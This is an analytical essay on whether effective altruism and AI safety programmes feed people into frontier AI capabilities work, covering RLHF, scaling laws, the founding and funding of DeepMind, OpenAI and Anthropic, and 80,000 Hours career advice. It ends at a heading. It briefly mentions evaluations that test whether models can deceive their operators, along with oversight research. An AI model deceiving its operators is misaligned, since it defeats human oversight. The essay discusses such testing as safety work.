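# The career pipeline from effective altruism into frontier AI capabilities work: does it exist, and how large is it?

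## What does the claim say, and which jobs count as capabilities work?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It took its name in 2011. Many members give to global health charities or campaign against factory farming. Others concluded that advanced artificial intelligence might one day kill or permanently disempower humanity, and the movement made that risk one of its main causes. The AI safety community consists of the people who work on, or organise around, catastrophic risk from AI. It overlaps with EA, but some of its members have never been involved in the movement, and many effective altruists work on other causes.

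Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They employ safety researchers but also build the systems that the safety community fears. EA donors pay for field-building, which some funders call capacity-building. It covers programmes, events, advice and grants meant to bring more people into safety work. Asya Bergal makes such grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder with roots in EA. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) reports that her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include MATS, a large fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with mentors; BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses; the careers charity 80,000 Hours; and several university groups.

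Critics suspect that some of these people end up building the systems they set out to make safe. A reader commenting on Bergal's post asked "to what extent do capacity-building efforts create pipelines into AI capabilities work", and added that this happens to some extent but that the size of the effect was unknown. Capabilities work here means work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more widely useful.

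### Four claims under one word

People who speak of a "pipeline" may be asserting any of four things:

- Existence: some people go from EA or an AI safety programme into capabilities work.
- Size: many people do.
- Excess: they do so more often than comparable machine-learning graduates.
- Cause: EA or the programme brought the move about, and without it they would have done something else.

One well-documented career is enough to show that the pipeline exists. Measuring its size requires both a count and a denominator, since twenty people out of forty is a very different finding from twenty out of four thousand. Showing that the share is unusually high also requires a base rate, meaning the share of a comparison group that takes the same kind of job. Showing that EA or a programme caused someone to take the job is harder still, because it depends on what the same person would have done if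 EA or the programme had not existed.

None of the last three follows from the others. Size could hold without excess if a programme sends many graduates to the labs only because the labs hire many people with machine-learning skills. Excess could hold without cause if EA attracts people who were already absorbed by powerful AI and would have sought out the labs anyway. A programme could also push some people into capabilities work and pull an equal number out of it, so that the overall rate looks ordinary even though the programme changed many careers.

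The alternative to a lab job may also be a job outside AI. Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. Before that, he had spent time with the EA group at Cambridge and had a career call with 80,000 Hours. He then did a year of AI safety internships, took a job at Anthropic, and settled on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. By his account, EA had a good deal to do with his joining a frontier lab. He belongs in a count of people whom EA sent into capabilities work only if interpretability research at a lab is classified as capabilities work.

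Claims about the pipeline's size can also confuse stock with flow. The stock is the number of people who hold a certain kind of job on one date, and the flow is the number who enter it over a period. When entries and exits are steady, the stock equals the yearly flow multiplied by the average stay in years, so twenty entrants a year who each stay three years make a stock of sixty. A large stock at a lab may reflect hiring from long ago and be weak evidence of what today's programmes produce. Measuring the flow only at graduation misses later job changes. A fellow who joins a lab's safety team and transfers to a product team two years later will still appear in the records as a safety placement.

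### Who comes from EA?

The simplest test is to ask people whether they are effective altruists. This respects how they see themselves, but it misses those who have moved on. *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a post from about 2023 on the movement's main forum, sketched how AI safety related to EA until around 2022 and then after the field had grown. One commenter likened EA to a university, where people learn what they came for and then leave. If that is right, a survey of current members will miss many of the people whose careers EA shaped most. Lab employees who have a company's reputation to consider also have another reason to drop the label.

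Attendance is easier to verify, because fellowships publish lists of their alumni and people list fellowships on their CVs. But attending an AI safety programme has become a poor sign of attachment to EA. Bergal thinks that many more people came to safety work through effective altruism before 2023, and that they now more often encounter AI safety directly. Another commenter on the forum post described someone at EA's 2023 London conference who had gone through an AI safety fellowship but hadn't realised the conference covered AI safety until someone suggested attending.

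A test based on funding is the broadest. It counts anyone who took a course, attended a workshop or joined a university group funded by a Coefficient Giving grant, including people who could not say what effective altruism is. This is the right test for finding out what donors' money has done, but a bad one for describing what these people believe.

That leaves motive, which is probably closest to what critics have in mind when they talk of idealists who build the thing they fear. It is also the hardest to observe, and people's motives are mixed. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, concedes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Few people would report such motives in a survey when they took the job.

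Bergal's team asked people what had influenced their careers, a measure that falls between attendance and motive. In its 2023 survey, 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, listed their four most important career influences without prompting. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding, a quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Bergal warns that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, and that people who knew who was asking may have had the funder's grantees in mind. A worse problem for the pipeline question is that the team sought out people in or near risk-reducing work, so the survey was bound to miss most of those who had left for ordinary capabilities jobs.

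The most workable approach is to count people from EA separately from programme alumni. People from EA are those who identify with the movement or have taken part in its groups, conferences or advice services. Programme alumni are those who completed an AI safety fellowship or course, whatever they think of EA. Many people belong to both groups, but a figure for one is not evidence about the other until someone has measured the overlap.

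### Which jobs are capabilities work?

Developers train a large language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which gives it much of its general ability. During post-training, developers shape how it uses that ability, so that it follows instructions, writes working code, reasons through long problems or refuses certain requests. Alongside the people who do this training, developers employ product engineers, security staff, lobbyists, recruiters and safety teams.

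Under the usual definitions, a job can count as both capabilities and safety work, because capabilities work is defined by its effect (more powerful or more useful systems) and safety work by its aim (to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm). 80,000 Hours, whose job board lists vacancies at the labs, calls the distinction between the two kinds of research "extremely fuzzy" in its advice. Having workers classify their own jobs does not solve the problem, since each worker must still decide where to draw the line.

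An engineer who joins a pretraining team because she believes a careful company should be ahead of careless ones is still doing capabilities work. Her motive may be sincere and her reasoning may be sound, but her work makes the model more powerful by the same amount as if she had joined for the salary. Her motive helps explain why she took the job and bears on whether that was wise, but not on how the job is classified. If it did, there would be almost no pipeline by definition, because nearly everyone who comes from EA can give an altruistic reason.

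An information-security engineer is harder to classify. She stops thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), which could otherwise reach people who would strip out the model's safeguards. The weights are also her employer's most valuable trade secret, and protecting them makes it easier for the company to sell to cautious customers. Her work doesn't directly make the model more capable, and much the same is true of policy and operations staff. But a recruiter who hires fifty pretraining engineers may well do more for capabilities than any one of them. If indirect effects count, it is hard to find a job at a lab that isn't capabilities work.

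Evaluations researchers test what a model can do, such as break into computer systems or deceive its operators. Some work at independent non-profits and others inside the labs. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) objects that findings about dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build new ones. This is possible, and a test that exposes a weakness also gives developers something to fix. But Ellen gives no example, and such tests are ordinarily used to tell people about a danger.

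Whether the founder of a for-profit safety start-up does capabilities work depends on what the company sells. A company that sells audits or monitoring tools is doing safety work. But if it sells training environments, the simulated tasks on which a lab's models practise, it is helping to make models more capable, even if its founder has a background in AI safety. The same company may sell monitoring tools one year and training environments the next.

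### The dispute over safety research at the labs

People disagree most about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) counts as capabilities work. In a typical version, people compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, one of the method's main developers, worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defends it as a necessary first step for safety. He argues that more ambitious schemes for supervising very capable AI also require a model to learn from expensive human judgement, so researchers had to make the simple version work before they could study where it fails.

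RLHF turned out to make products much better. In early 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a note by an alumnus of the MIT Media Lab, recommended the work even to "purely capabilities focused folks" because of that comparison. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the year.

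People disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Christiano answered that ChatGPT caught on because it was an easy-to-use conversational assistant, released when the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought that training on examples of good dialogue would have done nearly as well, and that the public was bound to notice soon anyway. He also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit, if applied to every important event in the industry, would add up to many times the actual growth in AI investment.

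Christiano's "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models placed him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten, and that it brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Ngo finds the defence suspect and cites the InstructGPT comparison against the claim that supervised training would have worked as well. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, replied that the result probably overstates RLHF's advantage, because the developers had trained the model to please the raters. Her caveat seems right to me, but the gain in usefulness is still large after allowing for it.

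It cannot show how many months sooner the industry moved. Neither the $10 billion nor the few days is based on a calculation.

Some people draw a general conclusion from this one method. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution from the start of 2026, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work". He said people usually picture capabilities researchers building a plane's engine while safety researchers work on the steering. But once RLHF let passengers trust that the plane would land where they wanted, he argued, more of them boarded and wanted a faster engine. Kidd was undecided about whether RLHF had been a mistake, and he thought somebody else would have developed it before long.

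Ngo goes further and argues that the distinction has lost most of its meaning. His evidence is a series of projects that their makers presented as alignment research, alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people intend:

- At OpenAI, safety-minded researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly on the grounds that a model able to look things up would be more honest. It became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.
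- DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that its developers trained with RLHF, fed into the later Gemini models.
- Anthropic's first paper described the construction of a general language assistant as a way to study alignment, which in Ngo's view meant inventing the product in order to have something to align.

Ngo was close to some of these events and relies in places on memory and private conversation. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. Ellen does think the work is harmful. She also argues that managers can direct a safety researcher to do research she never agreed to do, and that the researcher must comply or lose her job.

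The fullest reply comes from the head of Anthropic's team for scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Writing under Ngo's post, he granted that progress in alignment will almost inevitably speed up commercial use, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He also said that he now publishes less than he did, partly because some of his work makes models more commercially valuable. But he disputed that the work is therefore harmful. He argued that critics have to weigh the acceleration against the benefits, such as models that mostly don't cause havoc and that reason in text people can read. He compared people in his position to engineers who improve the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that they also make their army more effective. Ngo liked the analogy but used it to make his own point,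 that when weapons targeting becomes the normal career for people who want to prevent a war, nobody can tell which of them are still trying to prevent it.

Both men accept that much safety research at the labs makes models more useful. They disagree about whether the benefits outweigh that effect, but a definition for counting jobs does not have to settle this. It cannot take Kidd's formula literally, however, because every safety job would then count as a capabilities job, and every safety programme would feed capabilities by definition. RLHF is also an unusually strong example of safety research that made models more useful. Kidd observes that a good deal of excellent interpretability research uses models well behind the frontier, and no one in this dispute has shown that such work had a commercial effect close to RLHF's.

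### Narrow, middle and broad

Three definitions cover the reasonable positions.

On the narrow definition, capabilities work is technical work that directly raises the general ability of frontier models. It includes pretraining, scaling (training with more computing power and data), research on model designs and training methods, building infrastructure for large training runs, and post-training to improve reasoning, coding or autonomous action. The employer may be a frontier lab or one of its suppliers.

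The middle definition adds work that makes the models more widely useful or brings them to customers: the rest of product-directed post-training, product engineering, sales, and executive leadership of all this work. It excludes safety, security, policy and general operations. Of the three definitions, this is the closest to the ordinary meaning of "capabilities work".

Under the broad definition, every job at a frontier lab counts, including safety research, as does any job elsewhere that meets the middle definition. This definition suits people who think everyone at a lab works towards the same goal. Habryka came close to this view in the comments on Bergal's post, where he judged field-building largely by whether it funnels people into places with incentives to build more powerful AI.

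| Job | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer, whatever the motive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post-training for reasoning or coding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Founder of a start-up that sells training environments to labs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLHF to improve a product | No | Yes | Yes |
| Product engineer at a lab | No | Yes | Yes |
| RLHF as research on supervision, in a lab's safety team | No | No | Yes |
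| Interpretability or evaluations researcher at a lab | No | No | Yes |
| Security, policy or operations staff at a lab | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluations researcher at an independent non-profit | No | No | No |
| Founder of a start-up that sells audits or monitoring | No | No | No |

RLHF appears twice because work on it falls into both categories. According to Christiano, his team first refined the method until it seemed ready for production, then some members began applying it to products, and that effort split off into a separate team. Under the middle definition, those members changed category at that point, although they kept the same employer and used much the same technique.

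Such a change is hard to see from outside. Gabriel Wu, whose career Bergal also describes, is a "member of technical staff (alignment)" at OpenAI, and only the word in brackets shows that he works on alignment rather than capabilities. When a public profile gives only "member of technical staff", a researcher can confidently apply the broad definition but must either guess whether the person meets the other two or report them as unclassified.

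## Did people from effective altruism and AI safety found and build the frontier labs?

Under the middle definition, a frontier lab's executives and research leaders do capabilities work, whatever worries brought them into the field. A few such people could matter more than all the graduates of safety programmes combined. Their ties to EA vary by lab. Anthropic's founders and first investors had close ties to the movement. OpenAI's founders consulted people who worried about AI risk, but most had come from machine-learning research and Silicon Valley. DeepMind's founders started their company before the movement had a name.

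### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Many of the people who then worried about advanced AI had gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher whose essays attracted a following of self-described rationalists. A lot of his readers later joined EA. Yudkowsky warned that machines much cleverer than humans might destroy us, but he also said such machines were possible, which could encourage ambitious engineers. Legg accepted both ideas. He had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and discussed their dangers in it.

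Yudkowsky also ran an annual conference on AI with money from the investor Peter Thiel. According to LittleSis, a public database of ties among powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing for DeepMind. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which draws on the New York Times, says Hassabis caught Thiel's attention by talking about chess at a party at Thiel's house. Both accounts could be true if the conference led to the party invitation. So the AI risk community probably introduced DeepMind to its first major investor, although a founder as able as Hassabis might have found another.

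Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on AI risk, also invested in DeepMind. LittleSis lists him among the company's owners with Thiel, Elon Musk, the entrepreneur Scott Banister and the venture capital firm Horizons Ventures. Tallinn has said that his fund sat out the first funding round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He was correcting critics, who sometimes describe him as one of the people who got DeepMind started.

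### OpenAI

In early 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, published two blog posts about machine intelligence. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and asked governments to regulate its development. He also praised *Superintelligence*, a book on the subject by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, according to *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, a forum post that reproduces both pieces. They included Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the research institute that Yudkowsky had started. Altman gave special thanks to a third reader, the AI researcher Dario Amodei.

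OpenAI's future chief executive, Sam Altman, had absorbed the case for AI risk, and discussed it with people at the centre of that community, before he helped found the lab. Later that year he and Musk held a dinner with guests including the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Brockman recalls in *Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024) that Musk and Altman arrived with "a crisp vision of building safe A.I."

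Their plans support this. During its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI (2024) published a November 2015 email in which Altman proposed a non-profit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. He planned to write this rule into the bylaws and refer to it in researchers' contracts.

Fear of AI does not make someone an effective altruist, however, and OpenAI's first money came mostly from Silicon Valley. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* describes an early fundraising email by Brockman that came up at the trial. The email named Musk, Thiel, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as donors.

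EA money reached OpenAI in March 2017, more than a year after the lab's launch. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit the office about once a week.

Open Philanthropy's staff expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from how OpenAI spent the money. They reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. They also hoped to make safety research more respectable and to create better jobs for people who wanted to do it. They knew OpenAI spent most of its effort on advancing the state of the art, and counted this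 in its favour because they wanted a lab at the front of the field.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed some personal ties. By 2017, Amodei and Paul Christiano were both researchers at OpenAI and technical advisors to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A funder this close to a lab's researchers probably could not judge the lab with full detachment.

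People disagree about how much the grant changed. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who seems to have known the negotiations well recalled that Altman's attitude was closer to "we'd love to have you. no worries if not" than to an appeal for rescue. If so, OpenAI would have survived without Open Philanthropy. But $10 million a year was a large sum for the lab at the time. Four months after the grant, Sutskever proposed expanding its cluster from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors. In emails that OpenAI published, he put the cost at no more than $12 million for the hardware and $5–6 million to run it over the next year. One year's instalment of the grant would have covered more than half of that. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, and even money spent on safety salaries would have freed other funds for computing.

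It is also hard to establish what Karnofsky's board seat changed at OpenAI, though by one recollection he encouraged its leaders to spend time on safety and governance. He left the board in 2021. According to the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*, he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its policies for managing the risks of more powerful models.

### What safety-minded researchers built there

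Researchers with ties to EA and AI safety had a large part in two of the advances that made OpenAI's later products possible. In June 2017 Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown, with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg of DeepMind, published the paper that established the modern form of RLHF. They showed that people could teach a simulated figure to do a backflip by comparing pairs of short video clips, even though a good backflip is hard to define with a formula. Christiano, Amodei and Brown were also among the OpenAI researchers who applied the method to language models in 2019.

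The other advance was scaling. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and six colleagues at OpenAI published their study of scaling laws for language models. They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. When neither data nor training time held a model back, the curve was roughly

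L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant that the researchers estimated from their experiments. Under this formula, making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by about 0.84, which is a reduction of 16 per cent. They found similar curves for the amount of data and of computing power. The gains may look modest, but they were predictable. A lab could train small models cheaply, extend the curve, and estimate what a very expensive model would achieve before it paid for one.

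OpenAI acted on this later in 2020 by introducing GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 the year before. Brown was first author of the GPT-3 paper, Benjamin Mann second and Amodei last. This was capabilities work under even the narrowest definition. Amodei had safety reasons for doing it. He wanted to try human feedback on systems more realistic than toy environments, and he hoped that a careful group ahead of its competitors could take the time to make its models safe.

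The safety community deserves only part of the credit for the GPT models. Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind every GPT model, and Alec Radford and Sutskever, who came from mainstream machine learning, helped create the first GPT. But Amodei and his circle strongly influenced the decision to scale the models so quickly.

People disagree about how much this sped up AI development. Remmelt Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. He points out that Google's executives didn't invest heavily in language models until ChatGPT alarmed them. Christiano's guess of a few days doesn't settle the question because it is about his own work, and one researcher's effect may be small even if the lab's was large. Google's hesitation is decent evidence that OpenAI influenced the industry, but it doesn't show how long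 Google would have waited otherwise.

### Anthropic

Of the frontier labs, Anthropic has the closest ties to effective altruism and AI safety. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reports that at least nine of their colleagues followed them to Anthropic in 2021. These included Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Mann, so several of the people who had scaled OpenAI's models became founders of a competitor.

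Tallinn led the round in which Anthropic raised the $124 million. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation concerned with the risks of new technology; James McClave; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of EA's most prominent donors, led Anthropic's next funding round, which raised $580 million in 2022. Anthropic named two of his associates, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, among the other investors, along with Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. According to Tallinn, FTX put in $500 million of the total for shares without voting rights. On those figures, FTX supplied about 70 per cent of the money Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. FTX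 collapsed later that year, and a court convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

Tallinn doubts that the company needed investors like him. He believes its founders could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but preferred sympathetic investors because they did not want the pursuit of profit to dominate their early strategy. He allows that these investors' names may have helped with recruiting. As an investor, he has a motive to think his money made little difference to the pace of AI, but he is probably right about the first round, since the founders had just built GPT-3. His claim is more doubtful for the second round, because half a billion dollars was a lot for a company of about 40 people with no product on the market, and the round came months before ChatGPT sent investors looking for AI companies.

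Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from the effective altruism label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated, so a survey that asked people to label themselves would leave her out. She married Karnofsky in 2017, and her brother Dario advised the movement's largest funder while he worked at OpenAI. His advisory work is enough to include him in a count of people from EA, but marriage alone, or funding from Moskovitz or Tallinn alone, should not be enough to include anyone. The other founders' ties need to be checked individually.

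### Did field-building produce the labs?

Some critics draw these histories together into a single charge. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* suggested that, loosely speaking, all three labs resulted from efforts to build a community around existential risk. If one counts them, the reader added, those efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

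1. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others persuaded a small group of talented and wealthy people that superhuman AI was possible, dangerous and perhaps not far off.
2. Some of those people concluded that they should build it first, or pay someone they trusted to do so. The community's conferences and friendships connected founders with money.
3. DeepMind's progress then frightened others into founding OpenAI.
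4. OpenAI attracted researchers who cared about safety, and they scaled its models and made them easier to use.
5. Several of those researchers left to found Anthropic, with money from donors who shared their worries, and this added another competitor to the race.
6. Without the community, at least one of these labs would not have existed or would have advanced more slowly, so AI would now be less powerful and the world would have more time to prepare.

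The first two steps have good support. Altman's posts show directly that Bostrom's book influenced him, and Thiel met Hassabis through Yudkowsky's conference. The evidence for the third step includes a published email from February 2016, in which Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" rose every year and urged them to recruit with more urgency. He wrote it after OpenAI's launch, so it is better evidence of why he wanted the lab to hurry than of why he founded it. The papers and investment records establish most of steps four and five.

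The argument depends most on step six, which is also the hardest step to support. Supporting it requires comparing the real world with one in which nobody organised around AI risk. In that world, Hassabis might still have founded DeepMind, and Google would still have had the transformer, its own chips and a great deal of text. But the argument doesn't require that all three labs depended on the community. If only OpenAI did, and OpenAI alone prompted Google to move faster, the acceleration could still be large.

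Yudkowsky's conference and Bostrom's book count as field-building only in a loose sense, since neither resembled a modern fellowship. DeepMind was also at work before EA had a name or Open Philanthropy had made a grant. A critic can fairly blame the wider community of people worried about AI for the foundings, but they are much weaker evidence of what a student who joins MATS today will go on to do.

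Oliver Habryka, replying in the same discussion, partly accepted the charge. He found it "pretty plausible" that the total effect has been negative once the labs are included. But he argued that anyone who counts OpenAI and Anthropic as results of early community-building must also count its benefits. Those include a public record of having worried about AI for a long time and for altruistic reasons, and a body of thought that people all over the world now draw on when deciding what to do about AI. Habryka thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from the acceleration.

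Asya Bergal agreed with him but took a more favourable view of the overall effect. She thinks a world without the movement would have faced the same dangers more blindly and with less time for useful preparation. She doubts that avoiding the acceleration would have gained much time for useful reforms. She also expects today's programmes to speed up AI far less than the early community may have done, because so many people and so much money now enter the field for other reasons.

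The demand for symmetry is fair. A critic who blames the movement for everything that Altman did after reading Bostrom should also credit it for the people who took up safety research after reading the same book. But this argument applies only to judging the movement as a whole, and Bergal herself advises readers to judge field-building one intervention at a time. Someone who asks whether the 2017 grant was wise, or whether safety-minded investors should have backed Anthropic, can't offset the harms with the benefits of Bostrom's book, which appeared before either decision. The relevant benefit of the grant would be whatever Karnofsky achieved on the board. For the investment, it would be the safety research and the influence on other companies that Anthropic made possible, less the effect of another strong competitor.

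Bergal's view that the acceleration was modest is also disputed, since Ellen estimates a few years or more from OpenAI alone. Bergal gives no estimate, and she describes her view that the world would be less prepared without the movement as an intuition. That intuition is hard to test against the early history, because nobody has seen how governments and researchers would have responded to the same risks without the movement's warnings.

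### Why counting people misses this

A headcount can understate the influence of founders and research leaders, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose safety programmes sent 300 engineers into capabilities teams across an industry that already employed 10,000. If every engineer contributed equally and progress rose in proportion to their number, the industry would move 3 per cent faster, and advances that would have taken five years would arrive a little less than two months early. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, since the labs would have hired other people for many of those jobs and computing power also limits progress. Now suppose a dozen founders and research leaders caused one lab to exist, and the lab brought the same advances forward by a year. Those 12 people would have had more than six times the effect of the 300 engineers.

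Founders have this leverage because they decide what other people work on. In July 2017 OpenAI employed 55 people, and Sutskever planned to reach 200 by January 2020. Whoever persuaded such a small organisation to bet on scale directed the work of everyone it later hired. The approach also spread to competitors, who could read the results OpenAI's researchers published. A pretraining engineer who joins a lab of several thousand people today may be just as gifted, but she works on a research programme that others have chosen.

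Staff lists also omit people who mattered early. Only four of OpenAI's eleven founders still worked there by July 2024. Christiano left before the company released ChatGPT, so a later count of its staff would exclude him. Karnofsky helped govern OpenAI but was not on its research staff, and Tallinn and Moskovitz helped fund Anthropic without working there. Even an exact figure for the share of current lab employees with a background in EA would leave out most of the influence that EA and the AI risk community had on the labs in their first years.

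## Do EA career organisations direct people to the frontier labs?

80,000 Hours, the main careers adviser in effective altruism, recommends certain safety, policy and security jobs at frontier labs and advertises lab vacancies on its job board. It warns people away from most other jobs at the labs. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported 6.6 million website visits and 1,317 advising calls for 2024. It also said it was now focusing on helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks.

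80,000 Hours has indirect ties to the labs. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. 80,000 Hours discloses this in a footnote to its advice and adds that Amodei owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are a reason to check the arguments for the advice, though they don't make it wrong.

### How the advice changed

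80,000 Hours' main advice on the subject is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which its staff substantially rewrote in August 2024. In the original version, 80,000 Hours said that many lab jobs could help reduce the risk from AI, though some could do substantial harm. It guessed that slower progress in capabilities would be better, other things being equal, but argued that some capabilities work might reduce risk, partly because people had a poor record of predicting which research would help safety.

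While that version was still current, its author, Benjamin Hilton, replied to a complaint from Remmelt Ellen, the critic who considers safety research at the labs harmful. Hilton wrote that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. So 80,000 Hours did mean to send some people to labs for work other than safety. But "non-safety roles" includes office managers as well as pretraining engineers, so the phrase doesn't show which of these jobs he would have recommended.

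Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, announced the 2024 revision in a forum post, explaining that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about working for these companies (Koehler 2024). The new text describes several such events at OpenAI: the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days, senior safety researchers resigned over a lack of support, and the company had used financial pressure to stop departing staff from criticising it.

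Small changes in wording since May 2024 have all made 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* less favourable to working at these companies. In the May 2024 version, the first drawback listed was that the jobs could be extremely competitive. The first drawback is now the risk of contributing to AI systems that could cause extreme harm. The current version also refers to "some" promising roles instead of "many", and no longer lists the chance to shape a lab's approach to safety as an advantage.

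80,000 Hours now thinks that the vast majority of lab jobs mainly speed up progress towards transformative AI. These include jobs in sales, communications and human resources, as well as research on larger models. It advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they trust a lab's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about its being a force for good. This exception is large enough that a reader who already trusts Anthropic could take a pretraining job there and still be following the advice.

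The advice also treats work done after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, as less likely to speed up progress. This made more sense in mid-2024 than it does now, because the labs have since made large gains by training models to reason, which is done after pretraining.

80,000 Hours is stricter about two common defences of harmful jobs. The first is that a lab would fill the job anyway, so it makes no difference who takes it. 80,000 Hours replies that a lab usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the runner-up would probably have done less of the harmful work. The second is that someone can take a harmful job for a while to build career capital (skills, contacts and credentials), then move to safety work. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but it does not rule it out.

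### What eleven experts advised

80,000 Hours based the advice partly on surveys of people it considered well informed. For *Anonymous advice*, it asked 22 of them whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied. Roughly speaking, five were open to such jobs under certain conditions, four opposed them or were sceptical by default, and two thought the answer depended on the research. 80,000 Hours had chosen people with a range of views, so the split is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

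Those in favour mostly argued that one more employee adds little to capabilities and may learn a great deal. One expert estimated that an extra researcher would enlarge the field by one part in 6,000, based on the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. The expert thought the benefits to safety were likely to be much larger, since the same person could go on to lead a new area of safety research or influence a lab's decisions.

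The calculation treats all researchers as equally productive. Another expert objected that the best ones account for a large part of total progress, and these are the people frontier labs try hardest to hire. The first expert conceded that the argument fails for big actors such as funders. An organisation that advises thousands of people is closer to a funder than to a single job-seeker. If it persuaded 60 researchers to join capabilities teams, the same calculation would give an increase of 1 per cent.

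The opponents were mainly worried about time. One imagined that humanity would have five years between the invention of AGI and a catastrophe, and that an alignment problem would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study or 10 years with one. Researchers could then do half the work in the final five years, but they would need 10 years beforehand for the other half. For every year that capabilities work brought AGI forward, they would complete a twentieth less of the work. The figures are invented, and the argument is weaker if most of the useful work has to wait for more capable models, as some other experts believed.

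Even some of the experts who favoured lab jobs thought the lab environment would change people's minds. One advised new employees to keep friends who worry about AI risk, and would not be surprised to hear of someone who joined a lab to learn skills and came to dismiss the danger without hearing a good argument for doing so.

### The dispute over the job board

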